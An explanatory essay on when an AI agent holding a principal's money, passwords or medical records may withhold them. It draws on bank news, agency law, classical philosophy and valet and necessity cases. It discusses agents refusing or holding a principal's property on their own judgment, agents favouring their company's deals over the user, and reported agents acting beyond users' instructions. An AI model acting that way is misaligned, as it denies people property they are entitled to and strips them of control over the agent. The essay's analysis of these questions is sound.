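# When an AI custodian should withhold money, passwords or data from the person entitled to them

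## What an AI custodian holds and what its principal is entitled to

An AI agent is software that carries out a person's instructions by acting on other systems, such as by logging in, paying bills, sending messages and filing documents. It often needs the person's money, passwords or records to do this, and it may end up keeping them. Sooner or later the person will ask for something back when handing it over looks likely to do harm. People who look after other people's things have long faced the question of whether they should ever refuse such a request, and it now arises for software too.

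In a hypothetical case, Ruth is seventy-one and lives alone. For two years an agent run by a software company has managed her affairs. It holds her savings, $84,000, in an account that only it can operate. After a break-in it changed her email password, and it keeps the new one. It also stores the only complete copy of her medical file, which it collected for her from several clinics. At eleven one night Ruth writes that she wants everything at once: the money sent to an account number she pastes in, the password, and the file. Her messages are short and misspelt, which is unlike her. She won't say what the money is for, and she asks the agent not to tell her son.

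A woman's messages asking her AI custodian to hand over what it holds for her would look the same in three different situations. A fraudster may be dictating them over the telephone, she may be in despair and settling her affairs, or she may have found a flat and be leaving in the morning because her son has been bullying her.

### The terms

Ruth is the *principal*, the person for whom the agent acts and who is entitled to what it holds. The agent is an *AI custodian* because it has practical control over money, credentials or data that belong to her. Her savings are still legally hers, but only the agent can get the bank to move them. Her *entitlement* is her claim to have a thing when she asks for it, whatever her reason for asking. The money would still be hers even if she planned to spend all of it unwisely. An entitlement can come with terms, such as a notice period she agreed to, but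 it does not normally require her to use the thing sensibly.

*Withholding* means keeping something from the principal that she is entitled to have, for any length of time. A *hold* is a withholding with a fixed end date, during which someone checks the facts or another person decides. *Declining to act* means refusing to perform a task while leaving the principal free to do it by other means. If Ruth had her own login to the savings account and the agent refused to send money to the pasted number, she could send it herself through the bank's website. The refusal would delay her by ten minutes and might make her think. But Ruth has no login and can reach the money only through the agent, which therefore has *sole control*. The same refusal then keeps $84,000 from her for as long as the agent persists in it.

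That difference matters most when the agent is wrong. If an agent misjudges its principal and merely declines to help, she can get what she needs another way. If it has sole control of her property, she has to persuade it to reverse its decision or find someone with power over it, and at eleven at night there may be nobody. A sole custodian also can't stay out of the matter, as an agent can by declining a task, because it remains in charge of her property until it hands it over.

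Whether an AI custodian has sole control also depends on how much time there is. Within days, Ruth could probably recover her savings by taking her passport to a branch, and her email account through the provider's recovery process. The clinics could resend her records, but that would take longer. All of this is too slow if she is leaving in the morning, though the same delay would protect her savings from a fraudster who wants the money tonight.

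### Agents inside bank accounts

Ruth is invented, but some agents do hold the passwords to people's bank accounts. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) described large American banks finding outside agents at work in customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a login, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves. Morgan Stanley had begun to block such agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it, so that an agent could see a customer's finances but not act on them.

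A day later, Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cited two people familiar with the blocking and quoted JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who called it "just too risky" to let in any outside agent. One of its sources, who works in the industry, said that a transaction does not count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. A customer whose agent sends money to the wrong place may therefore find it hard to get the bank to cover the loss.

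The blocking is well documented. The more alarming claim, that some agents seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, rests on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The number of blocked agents may also be small. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said he gets a daily count and "it's not many", according to Dunya News.

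Most of these customers are better placed than Ruth, because someone who lends an agent a password usually still knows it and can log in and change it. Some firms also build in a way for customers to take back control. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts for agents at the brokerage Robinhood that isolate the agent's funds, set limits and include a kill switch, while the customer carries the risk. An agent is more likely to gain sole control without its user noticing. It may reset a password after a breach and store the new one, or open an account while doing a task, and the user never learns the login.

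If a bank blocks Ruth's agent as a precaution but still lets Ruth log in, it has only declined to deal with the agent. If the agent alone has the login, the same block also cuts Ruth off from her savings, which nobody at the bank intended. According to Mills, many banks cannot tell whether a user is directing what happens in an account. Ruth's agent has a similar difficulty, since it cannot tell whether anyone is directing Ruth.

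### Bailment, fiduciary duty and necessity

Nearly all the law on withholding concerns human custodians, and three parts of it come up again and again.

*Bailment* is the legal relation in which one person, the bailee, possesses goods that belong to another, the bailor, such as a watch left with a repairer, a suitcase with a friend or a car with a valet. The bailee must take reasonable care of the goods and return them whenever the bailor asks, unless the bailor has promised to leave them for a fixed term. English law has recognised since *Coggs v Bernard* in 1703 that a bailment can arise from an unpaid favour. A bailee who refuses without justification to return the goods commits *conversion*, the civil wrong of treating another's property as one's own, and good intentions are not generally a defence. These rules fit Ruth's case only loosely, because judges developed them for objects that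 only one person can hold at a time. Money in a bank account is a debt that the bank owes, two people can know the same password, and a custodian can hand over a medical file and still have it.

A *fiduciary* is someone legally bound to act loyally in another's interest within an agreed scope. Trustees, lawyers and agents in the legal sense are all fiduciaries. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) sets out the American rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative digest of the case law. An agency begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent then owes her duties of loyalty and care. It must also keep her property separate from its own, account for it, and pass on what it learns in the course of the work. The principal can give new instructions throughout the relationship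 and can end it.

Agents also have *implied authority* to do what they reasonably believe the principal has consented to. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant only to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has the authority to choose a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. Implied authority fills gaps in an instruction. It is much harder to use it to justify refusing an instruction as plain as Ruth's, unless something in her earlier dealings with the agent suggests that she would want it to refuse.

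*Necessity* is a defence for someone who interferes with another person's property to prevent a greater harm, but it doesn't oblige anyone to interfere. A standard American example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the waves repeatedly drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. A custodian who kept Ruth's money on this ground would need a real emergency and no milder way of dealing with it, and might still owe her compensation.

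### Who owes the duties

An AI agent is not itself a bailee or a fiduciary in law. Desai and Riedl disagree with legal writers who want to treat software agents as the law treats human ones. Agency rests on mutual consent, which software cannot give, and its rules work largely through fear of liability, which software does not feel. They had made the point about liability a year earlier in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), observing that a human agent who misbehaves, unlike a software agent, can face financial and even criminal penalties.

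The duties therefore fall on the people and companies behind the agent. A British Columbia tribunal took that view in a 2024 chatbot case that Desai and Riedl recount. Air Canada's customer-service software had promised a passenger a price it did not want to offer. The airline argued, in essence, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and the tribunal rejected that defence. The ruling came from a small-claims body and concerned bad information, so it only indicates how a court would treat a company whose agent would not return someone's savings, but Ruth seems to have no one else to sue.

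It is less clear how far a company's duties would reach. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks proposes that fiduciary duties should attach to the *deployer*, the company that offers the system to users. Whether they attach would depend on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. The duties would cover only what the system undertook to do, and the company could not disclaim them in its standard terms. If Ruth's company had sold its agent as a guardian for her savings, it would owe her loyalty and care in guarding them, but it would not owe her a doctor's duties merely because it stored her medical file. Marks thinks courts could begin recognizing these duties now, without new legislation. This is still a proposal, and the terms of service that companies write today conflict with it.

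Ruth's claim to her property is as strong against a company that uses software as against a neighbour with a strongbox. The analogy with human custodians is weaker for the pressure on whoever makes the decision. A valet who keeps a customer's keys risks being sued personally, but an agent that keeps a password bears no risk, and the company that does may have interests of its own. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. A company that earned fees on the balances its agents held would have a comparable reason to build an agent that treats requests like Ruth's as suspicious.

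### The deposit problem

Antiquity had few banks, so people left their valuables with one another. Paul Shorey remarks in a note to his translation of Plato's *Republic* (1930) that returning a deposit became the stock example of just conduct. In Book I, the elderly Cephalus praises wealth because it lets a man die without debts or deceptions on his conscience. Socrates asks whether justice means only telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He gives the example of a friend who leaves weapons with you while in his right mind, goes mad, and demands them back. Cephalus agrees with Socrates that everyone would admit you should not return them, and that you should not always tell him the truth either.

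His son Polemarchus argues that friends owe each other good and no evil, so a man who returns a deposit of gold is not giving his friend what is due if taking it will hurt him. Socrates rejects the larger rule behind this, that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, and concludes that it is never just to harm anyone. That conclusion is enough to justify withholding the weapons. The two men agree that the deposit is still due to the friend "in a sense", but neither considers what the holder should do with it meanwhile, or whether the friend gets it back once he recovers. Socrates also argues, jokingly, that whoever is clever at guarding money must be clever at stealing it, which ought to worry any custodian.

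In Book III of *De Officiis* (trans. Walter Miller, 1913), which deals with apparent conflicts between the right and the expedient, Cicero returns to the case of the madman with a sword and reaches the same answer. He adds the case of a man who has left money with you and now means to make war on your country. Cicero says you should not return that deposit either, because you would be acting against the republic, which ought to be dearest to you. His general reason is that acts that are right in themselves, such as keeping a promise or restoring a deposit, can cease to be right when circumstances change. The second depositor is sane and knows what he wants the money for, and the reason to withhold it is what he would do to other people.

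Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, was the most practical of the three. In an article of the *Summa Theologiae* on whether restitution must always be made to the person from whom one took a thing, he considers the madman's sword as an objection to a general duty to give things back. If the thing appears likely to do grave injury to its owner or someone else, the holder should not return it "there and then". He must not treat it as his own, however, and must either keep it to return at a fitting time or pass it to someone who will keep it more securely. Aquinas reasons that restitution exists for the good of the person who receives it, since possessions are useful. This explains keeping a sword from a man who might fall on it better than it explains keeping it from a man who might use it on his neighbour, a case Aquinas includes without giving a separate reason. Elsewhere in the article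 he allows that in extreme need a man may even take another's property to help a parent, which is close to the modern defence of necessity.

In all of these examples the danger is part of the story. The friend *is* mad, and the other man *is* going to war. Ruth's agent has some misspelt messages and a strange account number. Once the danger is a guess, people who agree about the sword can disagree about Ruth, and they give five main answers:

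- The agent should return everything on demand, because the things are hers and so are her reasons.
- The agent should withhold only to protect other people, where handing something over would do serious harm to someone besides Ruth.
- The agent should withhold to protect Ruth herself, either only where her choice is uninformed, coerced or impaired (*soft paternalism*) or even where it is informed and competent (*hard paternalism*).
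- The agent should withhold only under an *advance arrangement*, an instruction Ruth gave beforehand to refuse a later request under conditions she stated.
- The agent should hold the things briefly, to a fixed deadline, while a human being decides.

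## The case for returning on demand

The simplest of the five answers is that Ruth's agent should give her what she asks for. The savings are hers, and she let the agent hold them so that it could pay her bills. She never asked it to judge whether she should have them back. If the agent may refuse whenever it expects harm, Ruth needs its consent for any large use of her own savings. Joint owners of a house are in a similar position, but each of them has a stake in it, while the agent put no money into Ruth's savings and has nothing to lose.

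People who hold this view can admit that Ruth may be about to make a terrible mistake and still deny that the decision belongs to whoever happens to be holding the money. They can also point out that refusing her may be the mistake. If Ruth is trying to get away from her son, an agent that keeps her savings to protect her leaves her within his reach.

### Drunk drivers and their cars

American courts have considered this question in cases about drunk drivers, who are a much clearer danger than anything in Ruth's messages. In the leading case, Donald Lewis left his car at a parking lot in Nevada. According to the complaint, he came back drunk, and the attendants knew it but gave him the car anyway. The car then struck and killed a pedestrian, whose heirs sued the parking company. The courts dismissed the suit before trial, so nobody proved these allegations.

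The heirs relied on *negligent entrustment*. Someone who controls a thing is liable under this rule for the harm that follows if they let another person use it when they know, or should know, that the person is likely to use it dangerously. Lending a car to a drunk friend is an example. In *Mills v. Continental Parking Corporation*, Justice Thompson (1970) explained for a unanimous Nevada Supreme Court why the rule did not apply to the parking company. The company became a bailee by taking a fee, the keys and control of the car, and issuing a ticket. A bailee must return the car when the owner asks for it, and if the bailee refuses, the law presumes conversion. The bailment ended when Lewis came back and paid, and the company then lost its right to control the car. Since negligent entrustment requires a right of control, the company could not have "entrusted" Lewis with a car that was already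 his to take.

Thompson also worried about where liability would end. A year earlier, the court had ruled that a tavern keeper who unlawfully sold alcohol to a driver did not have to compensate the families of the pedestrians the driver killed. If the parking company had to pay, it was hard to tell who else might have to, and the court declined "to venture into that wonderland".

Courts in other states reached the same result and gave further reasons. In December 1994 Jerome Butzen took his car to an Illinois dealer. According to the complaint, he was visibly drunk. The staff fixed a tyre and a headlight, took payment and returned the car. Soon afterwards he collided with a car driven by Phillip Umble, who died. In *Umble v. Sandy McKie & Sons, Inc* (1998), Justice McLaren held that a person can entrust something only if they have a "superior right to control" it. Once Butzen had paid and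 asked for his keys, the dealer "had no discretion to refuse without being found liable for conversion".

McLaren also gave a practical reason. A car seller can ask to see a driving licence, but a mechanic without a breathalyser cannot be certain that a customer is too drunk to drive, because people behave erratically for many reasons. The opinion quotes a New Jersey ruling, *Lombardo v. Hoag* (1993), in which the judges refused to make a man responsible for stopping a drunken friend from reclaiming his own car. They pointed out that anyone who kept the keys would risk being sued for conversion or even charged with theft, and that the law did not clearly protect someone who was honestly mistaken about the owner's sobriety. They also feared that criminals would use the same excuse.

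Nicole Weber's family had a better argument in Florida. Weber died as a passenger of Michael Price, who had collected his car from a valet while visibly drunk. The state's Supreme Court had by then allowed a suit against a shop that sold a gun to a drunk customer, and Weber's mother argued that a car is dangerous in the same way. In *Weber v. Marino Parking Sys., Inc*, Judge Northcutt (2012) agreed that it is, but rejected the claim against the valet because a valet has a legal duty to deliver the owner's property, whereas a shop may refuse to sell and a lender may refuse to lend.

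Northcutt used the same distinction to explain an awkward earlier case. During a brawl, a man asked a woman to fetch his gun from his glove compartment. She did, he shot the person he was fighting, and a jury found her liable. The gun belonged to him, just as the weapons in Plato's example belonged to the madman. Unlike the valet, she was liable because she had no obligation to fetch the gun.

In *Moranko v. Downs Racing*, unlike the earlier cases, the person who died was the car's owner. Richard Moranko, who was 38, collected his car from the valets at the Mohegan Sun casino in Pennsylvania one evening in January 2011 and drove off the road. *Valets And Drunk Patrons*, a CBS item by Feldman, gives his blood alcohol as 0.329, about four times the usual American limit for driving. His mother sued, and in 2015 the Pennsylvania Superior Court ruled against her by six judges to three. Judge Panella,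 writing for the majority, assumed that Moranko had been visibly drunk, adopted the Nevada reasoning, and could not find that the casino had "the power, let alone the duty" to keep his keys. The state's Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to an update to Tort Talk's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Reaffirms Ruling* (2015).

### How far the cases reach

Each of these rulings protects a custodian who handed something over. The argument relies mostly on the threat of a conversion suit, but that threat is only a prediction, since no owner in these cases was suing a valet for keeping his keys. Conversion also requires an unjustified refusal, and Thompson did not consider whether the owner's drunkenness might justify one. In California, Scoville (1988), in *Knighten v. Sam's Parking Valet*, thought that a valet has a right to keep a drunk customer's car but no duty to do so.

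Courts have also reached different results when parents were storing a gun. In *Payberg v. Harris*, Judge Plank (1996) applied the usual rule to a Colorado couple who had been storing a rifle for their adult son. They took it to him in another town at his request. About a week later, while drunk, he tried to shoot out a car's tyre and killed a passenger. Plank held that the couple were not liable because their control of the rifle had always been subject to their son's, and therefore declined to decide what they had known about his drinking.

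Arms and the Law's *AZ appellate decision on negligent entrustment* summarises *Tissicino v. Peterson*, a 2005 case in which an Arizona court was less forgiving. A mother had given a gun back to her adult son, who had an IQ of 74, drank heavily and had once shot himself by accident. While drunk, he accidentally killed someone, and the court allowed the claim against her to go to trial. The gun's history was more complicated than the rifle's, because the father had given it to the son twenty years earlier and later taken it back. Even so, a parent who returns a gun in Arizona cannot count on the protection the Colorado parents had.

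Arizona judges have also set a limit that supporters of return on demand should accept. At a Scottsdale resort in 2012, a man who was high on drugs told a valet, "Give me the Porsche, man!" He had no ticket, would not give his name and did not own the car. The valet gave him the keys, and he crashed into a family's car, killing one of them. In *Verduzco v. American Valet*, Judge Thumma (2016) read the Nevada and Florida rulings as giving a drunk owner an absolute right to his car. He still let the family sue for negligent entrustment, because a valet has complete control of a car against everyone except its owner.

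Returning on demand therefore means returning to the right person, and Ruth's agent can insist on confirming that she is the one writing. If a fraudster has got into her account, sending him the money does not return it to her. But if he is instead on the telephone telling her what to type, the request does come from her, so this check will not protect her.

The agent would return Ruth's savings by putting them under her own control, for instance by getting her a login to the account. Sending $84,000 to a pasted account number is not quite a return. Once Ruth controlled the money, the agent could decline to make the transfer without withholding anything, and a fraudster would have to talk her through one more step.

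The comparison with valets both supports and weakens the case for return. A drunk man poses a visible and deadly danger, and he can take a taxi if the valet keeps his car for the night. If judges would not require a custodian to withhold something even then, it is hard to see why they would require it when the danger is a guess and the owner would lose far more. But a valet meets a stranger for about a minute, while Ruth's agent can compare tonight's messages and payments with two years of earlier ones. McLaren's point about the breathalyser has less force against a custodian with that much information.

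A case closer to that of an AI custodian is *Tavares v. Zipcar, Inc*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in January 2026. Mohammed Ismail, a student who had been drinking at a party, used an app to reserve a car from the rental company Zipcar. The app asked him only when and where he wanted the car. He unlocked it with a membership card and crashed within ten minutes, leaving his passenger, Mauricio Tavares, paraplegic. The court held that Zipcar had no duty to check whether Ismail seemed impaired. It relied on a statute that lets such companies rent out cars without meeting the customer, and said that any wider duty was for the legislature to create.

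The case is only a partial match, because Zipcar owned the car and could have refused to rent it. The court also noted that a rental company can be liable if a clerk at the counter sees obvious signs that a customer is drunk. Ruth's agent is more like the clerk than the card reader, because it reads what she writes.

### Keeping control of the agent

Returning things on demand also helps a principal keep control of a software agent. She may dismiss the agent, but if it holds her money, dismissing it is of little use until she gets the money back. Suppose Ruth decides that her agent is managing her affairs badly and wants to move to another company's. If the agent may keep her savings whenever it expects that returning them would harm her, it may keep them now if it judges the move harmful. It could refuse without any wish to stay in business, simply because it is mistaken about her interests,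 and that same mistake may be her reason for dismissing it.

AI safety researchers usually discuss this problem in terms of shutting a system down, as in the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine has reason to let a person turn it off. But Ruth may be able to switch her agent off at any time and still be no better off, because only the agent can access the account. To have control over the agent, she must also be able to get her things back.

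An agent that always returns things is also easier to test. If Ruth asks for fifty dollars on an ordinary day and receives it, she has some evidence that the agent will also return her money in a crisis. She learns much less from this test if the agent uses its discretion, because it is most likely to refuse her in a crisis, which she cannot easily rehearse.

This argument is weaker where a person can quickly overrule the agent. If the company keeps someone on duty at eleven at night who can release Ruth's money, a refusal still leaves humans in charge. But an agent that follows the company's policy against the wishes of Ruth, its principal, is not under her control, and a company that earns fees on the balances may be slow to overrule it.

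Scale also matters, because a company's agent may apply the same mistaken policy to everyone it serves, whereas a valet who misjudges a customer keeps one car. Suppose an agent with two million users treats bad spelling and an unfamiliar account number as signs of fraud, and one user in a thousand sends such a message each month for an innocent reason. The agent would deny two thousand people a month access to their own money. Many of them might be dyslexic, ill or writing in a second language, so the agent could refuse the same people repeatedly. Two thousand separate valets would also make mistakes, but not all the same one, and customers could persuade some of them to change their minds.

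The same arithmetic counts against a policy of always returning things. Once fraudsters learn that an agent will release everything to a user who has passed an identity check, they can try the same script on all two million users. Scale makes any bad policy worse, so it does not by itself favour return. It is, however, a reason not to leave the decision to an agent's untested judgment, because no one would know how many people a mistake had affected until the complaints came in.

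Finally, the courts assumed that a custodian who refused would have to answer for it. An AI agent isn't deterred by that, and the company behind it may prefer one angry customer to a publicized death. A valet also has the unpleasant task of facing the person whose keys he is keeping, while software can keep refusing without that discomfort.

The law could push companies further toward withholding. McLaren mentions an Arkansas case in which a court would not dismiss a claim against a car dealer for returning a car. The customer had not yet paid, so the dealer was free to keep the car, and that freedom exposed it to liability for returning it. If AI companies had a general freedom to withhold, their lawyers would probably advise them to use it whenever there was doubt, and users like Ruth would suffer as a result.

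### Warning, calling for help and handing over

A custodian can return something and still speak up about the danger. The dissent in *Moranko* gives an example from the record. The casino's director of security, Dennis Driscoll, testified that "house policy" was to try to get drunk customers home safely. Staff would try to talk them out of driving, look for another way home and, if that failed, tell the police. Nicholas Keeler, a valet, said he would ask a customer whether he was all right to drive and offer coffee, a ride or a taxi. "If they argue, there's nothing we can do," he added, though he would call a supervisor before letting a visibly drunk customer get into the car.

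In *Moranko, F. v. Downs Racing*, Judge Mundy (2015) thought this evidence was enough to send the case to trial. She relied on section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes people who undertake to protect someone else liable for physical harm caused by their carelessness, if it increased the risk or the other person was relying on them. She thought the casino had taken on a duty to protect drunk customers from driving, and that a jury should decide whether it had failed. She expressed no opinion on what valets in general owe to drunk customers. Panella answered that the casino's policy aimed only to keep drunk people off the gambling floor, and that Moranko's mother had raised section 323 too late.

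The two opinions disagree less than the vote suggests. Mundy quotes testimony that the valets had "the power to stall", but the policy she describes consisted of persuasion, offers of transport and a call to the police. A casino could have a duty to do all of that carefully and still have no right to keep the car. Her reasoning should worry an AI company that advertises its agent as a protector, since users may rely on the protection. A promise to withhold could create a duty to withhold. In *Williams v. Saga Enter., Inc*, Croskey (1990) allowed a claim to proceed over a restaurant employee's alleged undertaking to keep a customer's keys if he was unfit to drive.

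Ruth's agent could follow the casino's policy fairly closely. It could tell her that it hasn't seen the account number before and that fraudsters often coach people through requests like hers. It could ask whether she is safe, give her the number of her bank's fraud line or a crisis line, and alert a person at the company. Then it would hand over what she asked for. Calling the wrong person for help can do as much damage as withholding, so the agent should not call her son, whom she has asked it not to tell and who may be the reason she is leaving.

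A custodian that returns things on demand has to make the call and hand them over without waiting for a reply. If the agent waits for someone to answer first, even with good intentions, it has placed a hold on Ruth's property.

Returning on demand is difficult to defend when the custodian knows that harm is about to follow. Suppose an agent keeps the code to a man's gun safe, and he asks for it and writes that he is going to shoot his brother. The agent can plead with him, call the police and warn the brother. But if it then sends the code, he can open the safe within a minute, and the police may take ten minutes to arrive.

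Under the Restatement, a person who knows of someone else's wrong and gives "substantial assistance" can be liable for it. This weakens one possible argument for return on demand, that the man alone is responsible for what he does with his own gun. In *Umble* the family also argued that the dealer had given Butzen such assistance. McLaren rejected the argument because Butzen could have driven anyway and the repairs had arguably made the car safer. Neither reason applies to the gun safe, because the agent would be supplying the one thing the man lacks after he has told it why he wants it.

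A better reply is that agents allowed to refuse this man will also refuse thousands of people whose requests only resemble his. That worry is serious when an agent infers danger from spelling mistakes and an odd hour. It is much weaker when the man has announced the killing himself, because a company could write an exception for stated threats of imminent violence without letting its agent guess about anything else. The agent would still make mistakes, since people joke and exaggerate, but delaying a code seems minor compared with the loss of the brother's life. Someone who accepts this exception gives up the absolute right that Thumma found in the Nevada and Florida cases, but can still hold that an agent should return a person's property when it merely suspects that harm will follow.

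The case for returning on demand is stronger when the only life in danger is the owner's and the property is money. If Ruth is in despair, keeping $84,000 from her may do little to keep her alive, and it could confirm her sense that she has no say in her own affairs. A call to someone trained to help would probably do more, and the agent can make that call whether or not it returns the money.

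## The case for withholding to protect other people

Those who favour withholding to protect others argue that owning a thing never included a right to injure someone with it. If a man wants the code to his gun safe so that he can get his gun and shoot his brother, they say, an agent that keeps the code does not stop him from doing anything he had a right to do. On this view, a custodian may keep what it holds whenever releasing it would probably cause serious harm to a third person, but not because the owner might harm himself.

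The ancient example is Cicero's sane depositor, who wants his money back to make war on the republic. Graziano (2023), in *The Stewardship Model of Necessity*, finds a related idea in medieval thinking about property. A landowner had the first claim on what his land produced, but he also had a "grave responsibility" to use it well for the community and to give from his surplus. If he failed to, the poor kept a right to take it. Graziano thinks this older understanding makes better sense of some modern rules, above all the defence of necessity.

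But the fact that a car owner has no right to drive drunk doesn't show that he has no right to get his car back, let alone that whoever is holding it may refuse him. Most people own things they could use to hurt someone, and their neighbours may not confiscate those things in advance. Supporters of withholding therefore need a rule that lets a private person step in. American law offers two candidates, the right to stop a crime and the defence of necessity.

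### A right to keep the car, but no duty

On 2 June 1983 Bonnie Vanderwerff left her Mercedes with the valets at Cano's, a Californian restaurant, and drank until she was clearly unfit to drive. According to the complaint, staff of the restaurant and the valet company knew this, and both businesses had kept cars and keys from drunk customers before. The valets still gave her the car. She drove out of the car park and hit Linden and Linda Knighten, who were standing outside another restaurant. The Knightens sued both businesses, and the trial court dismissed the claims before hearing any evidence.

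In *Knighten v. Sam's Parking Valet*, Scoville upheld the dismissal. Under California law, people generally have no duty to control what someone else does unless they have a special relationship with that person or with the likely victims. California courts had already held that police officers who stop a drunk driver and then let him go have no such relationship, and Scoville saw no reason to demand more of a car park than of the police. The earlier refusals did not change the result, because neither Vanderwerff nor the Knightens had relied on them.

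The Nevada court had reached the same result, but Scoville declined to base it mainly on a valet's obligation to return the car. Anyone in California may interfere with an attempt to commit a crime, and drunk driving is a crime. The businesses "could have lawfully retained the vehicle", just as an ordinary citizen may arrest someone who commits an offence in front of him. But Scoville wrote that a right to act is "far different from a duty to act". The valet may therefore choose. If he keeps the car, the owner should lose a suit for conversion, and if he returns it, the people she runs over cannot recover from him.

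A footnote complicates this freedom. In a few cases, courts had let victims sue the police because officers had arrested a drunk driver and then failed to secure him or his car properly. Once the officers had stepped in, they had to be careful. A valet who hands over the keys hasn't stepped in, so he would, "somewhat ironically", acquire a legal duty only if he tried to stop the owner driving. This could give an AI company a reason not to let its agent intervene. The company may owe the victim nothing if the agent ignores a threat and sends the money, but the victim has an argument for liability if the agent keeps the money for two days and then releases it through a clerical error.

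It is unclear how much weight to give Scoville's remark about keeping the car. Nobody in the case had kept one, so the court did not need to decide whether that would have been lawful, and one of the three judges declined to adopt all of the reasoning. A Florida appeal court soon followed the ruling on duty. In *Blocker v. WJA Realty Ltd*, Lehan (1990) cited it when rejecting a claim against the owner of a jai alai arena whose valets had returned a car to an obviously drunk customer. But Florida took the opposite position on the right to keep a car. Marshall Dennehey's *Valet service cannot be held liable for negligently entrusting a motor vehicle*, a law firm's summary of the later case about Nicole Weber's death, reports that the valet company had no right to keep the car once its owner had paid. The judges in *Moranko* also doubted that a casino had such a power.

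Even in California, the right to withhold may be narrower than an AI custodian would need. Vanderwerff was about to commit a crime a few yards from the valets. The right may not cover a man who asks his AI custodian for money on Monday and talks of hurting someone at the weekend, because he is not yet attempting a crime.

### The conditions of necessity

The defence of necessity can apply even when no one has been caught committing a crime. Sussmann (2018), in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*, notes that the harm averted need only be substantially equal to the damage done, and that it may threaten a third person. A custodian can therefore use the defence without being in danger.

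The need to protect other people can also override an owner's express wishes. According to the complaint in a Vermont case, a man was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm began, and he tied his sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, destroying the sloop and injuring the family. Munson (1908), in *Ploof v. Putnam*, allowed the man's claim against the dock owner. Munson wrote that necessity can justify interfering with land or goods, and that it "applies with special force to the preservation of human life".

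One precedent is *Mouse's Case*, an English decision from 1609. A ferry carrying forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London met a storm, and one passenger saved it by throwing another's casket overboard. The judges held that he had acted lawfully. An AI custodian that withholds the code to a gun safe overnight imposes a much smaller loss on the safe's owner.

Under section 262 of the American Restatement (Second) of Torts, *public necessity* excuses someone who interferes with another person's goods because he reasonably believes he must do so to avoid "a public disaster". An agent that kept a login from an engineer who planned to poison a town's water could rely on this rule. According to *Necessity*, a class handout from Lewis & Clark Law School, public necessity is a complete defence at common law, so a person who acts under it normally pays nothing.

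Section 263 covers *private necessity*, which applies when the danger is to particular people. An AI custodian would need this rule more often. In *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Christie (2006) compares the section's two versions. The 1934 version let someone use another person's goods only to prevent death or serious injury, and left open whether he could take them if their owner objected. The 1965 version also let him take them to save property, and over the owner's objection. The drafters admit in their notes that there is "scarcely any authority" for the rule. Christie thinks they went too far. He accepts that people may destroy property to save a life, but denies that a private person may use or consume someone's property when the owner objects. Keeping a password from its owner falls between these two cases, since the owner objects but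 the custodian consumes nothing.

Lawyers in England and Canada have not settled whether private necessity is a full defence. According to UBC Wiki, one view is that it stops the owner from getting a court to forbid the interference beforehand, but not from suing for damages afterwards. The same entry lists conditions that the legal scholar Graham Virgo proposed for a defence. The danger must be real and imminent, and the person claiming the defence must not have caused the emergency through his own negligence. His conduct must be reasonable, and the harm he does must be less than the harm he averts.

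A requirement that harm be imminent is awkward for a custodian. If the man says he will shoot his brother when the brother gets back from holiday next week, the police have a week to deal with him. Strictly, this is not an emergency, and the agent should give him the code. A supporter of withholding can answer that this is the agent's last chance to act, because it can't take the code back. That is a good reason to measure imminence from the custodian's last chance to prevent the harm. But this measure is also dangerous, because every request is the custodian's last chance, so it could justify withholding even when the harm is months away.

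The defence is also weaker if something milder would have worked. The dock owner in Vermont complained that the sailor had not ruled out tying up just as safely to something else, and Munson left that to be decided on the evidence. The same point decided a New York case, *Barton-Barnes, Inc. v. State*. A transformer fire in February 1981 spread toxic chemicals through a state office building in Binghamton and contaminated a leased car in the basement. The state took the car, made some attempt to clean it and then destroyed it. The Appellate Division accepted that the state could lawfully take the car but made it pay for destroying it. The only cleaning that officials could describe was a single attempt with a common household cleaner.

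A custodian's lawful refusal can become unlawful over time. An agent might reasonably keep a man's money overnight while the police visit him. If it still has the money a month later because nobody at the company has looked at his case, necessity no longer justifies keeping it.

Someone must also judge whether the conditions are met, and the owner and the custodian will often disagree. On Christmas Eve 1849 the alcalde of San Francisco, its chief official, had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owners, who had been carrying out their belongings, sued him. California's Supreme Court ruled against them in *Surocco v. Geary*, included in CALI's online casebook *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*. The judges thought that an owner's judgment is "clouded by interest", so the person who acts has to rely on his own. He is liable unless he can clearly show that the destruction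 was actually or apparently necessary. The judges conceded that irresponsible people would sometimes destroy property for no good reason under this rule. An AI agent usually has less evidence than the alcalde, who could see the fire, because it has only what someone has typed.

### Who pays when the custodian was right

Under the rule in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, the case of the ship in Duluth, a person can act rightly and still owe money. No tug would come out in the storm, so the crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the mooring lines as they wore or broke. Because they had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock, the shipowner had to pay $500. The majority compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they considered the damage an accident of the storm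 for which nobody was to blame.

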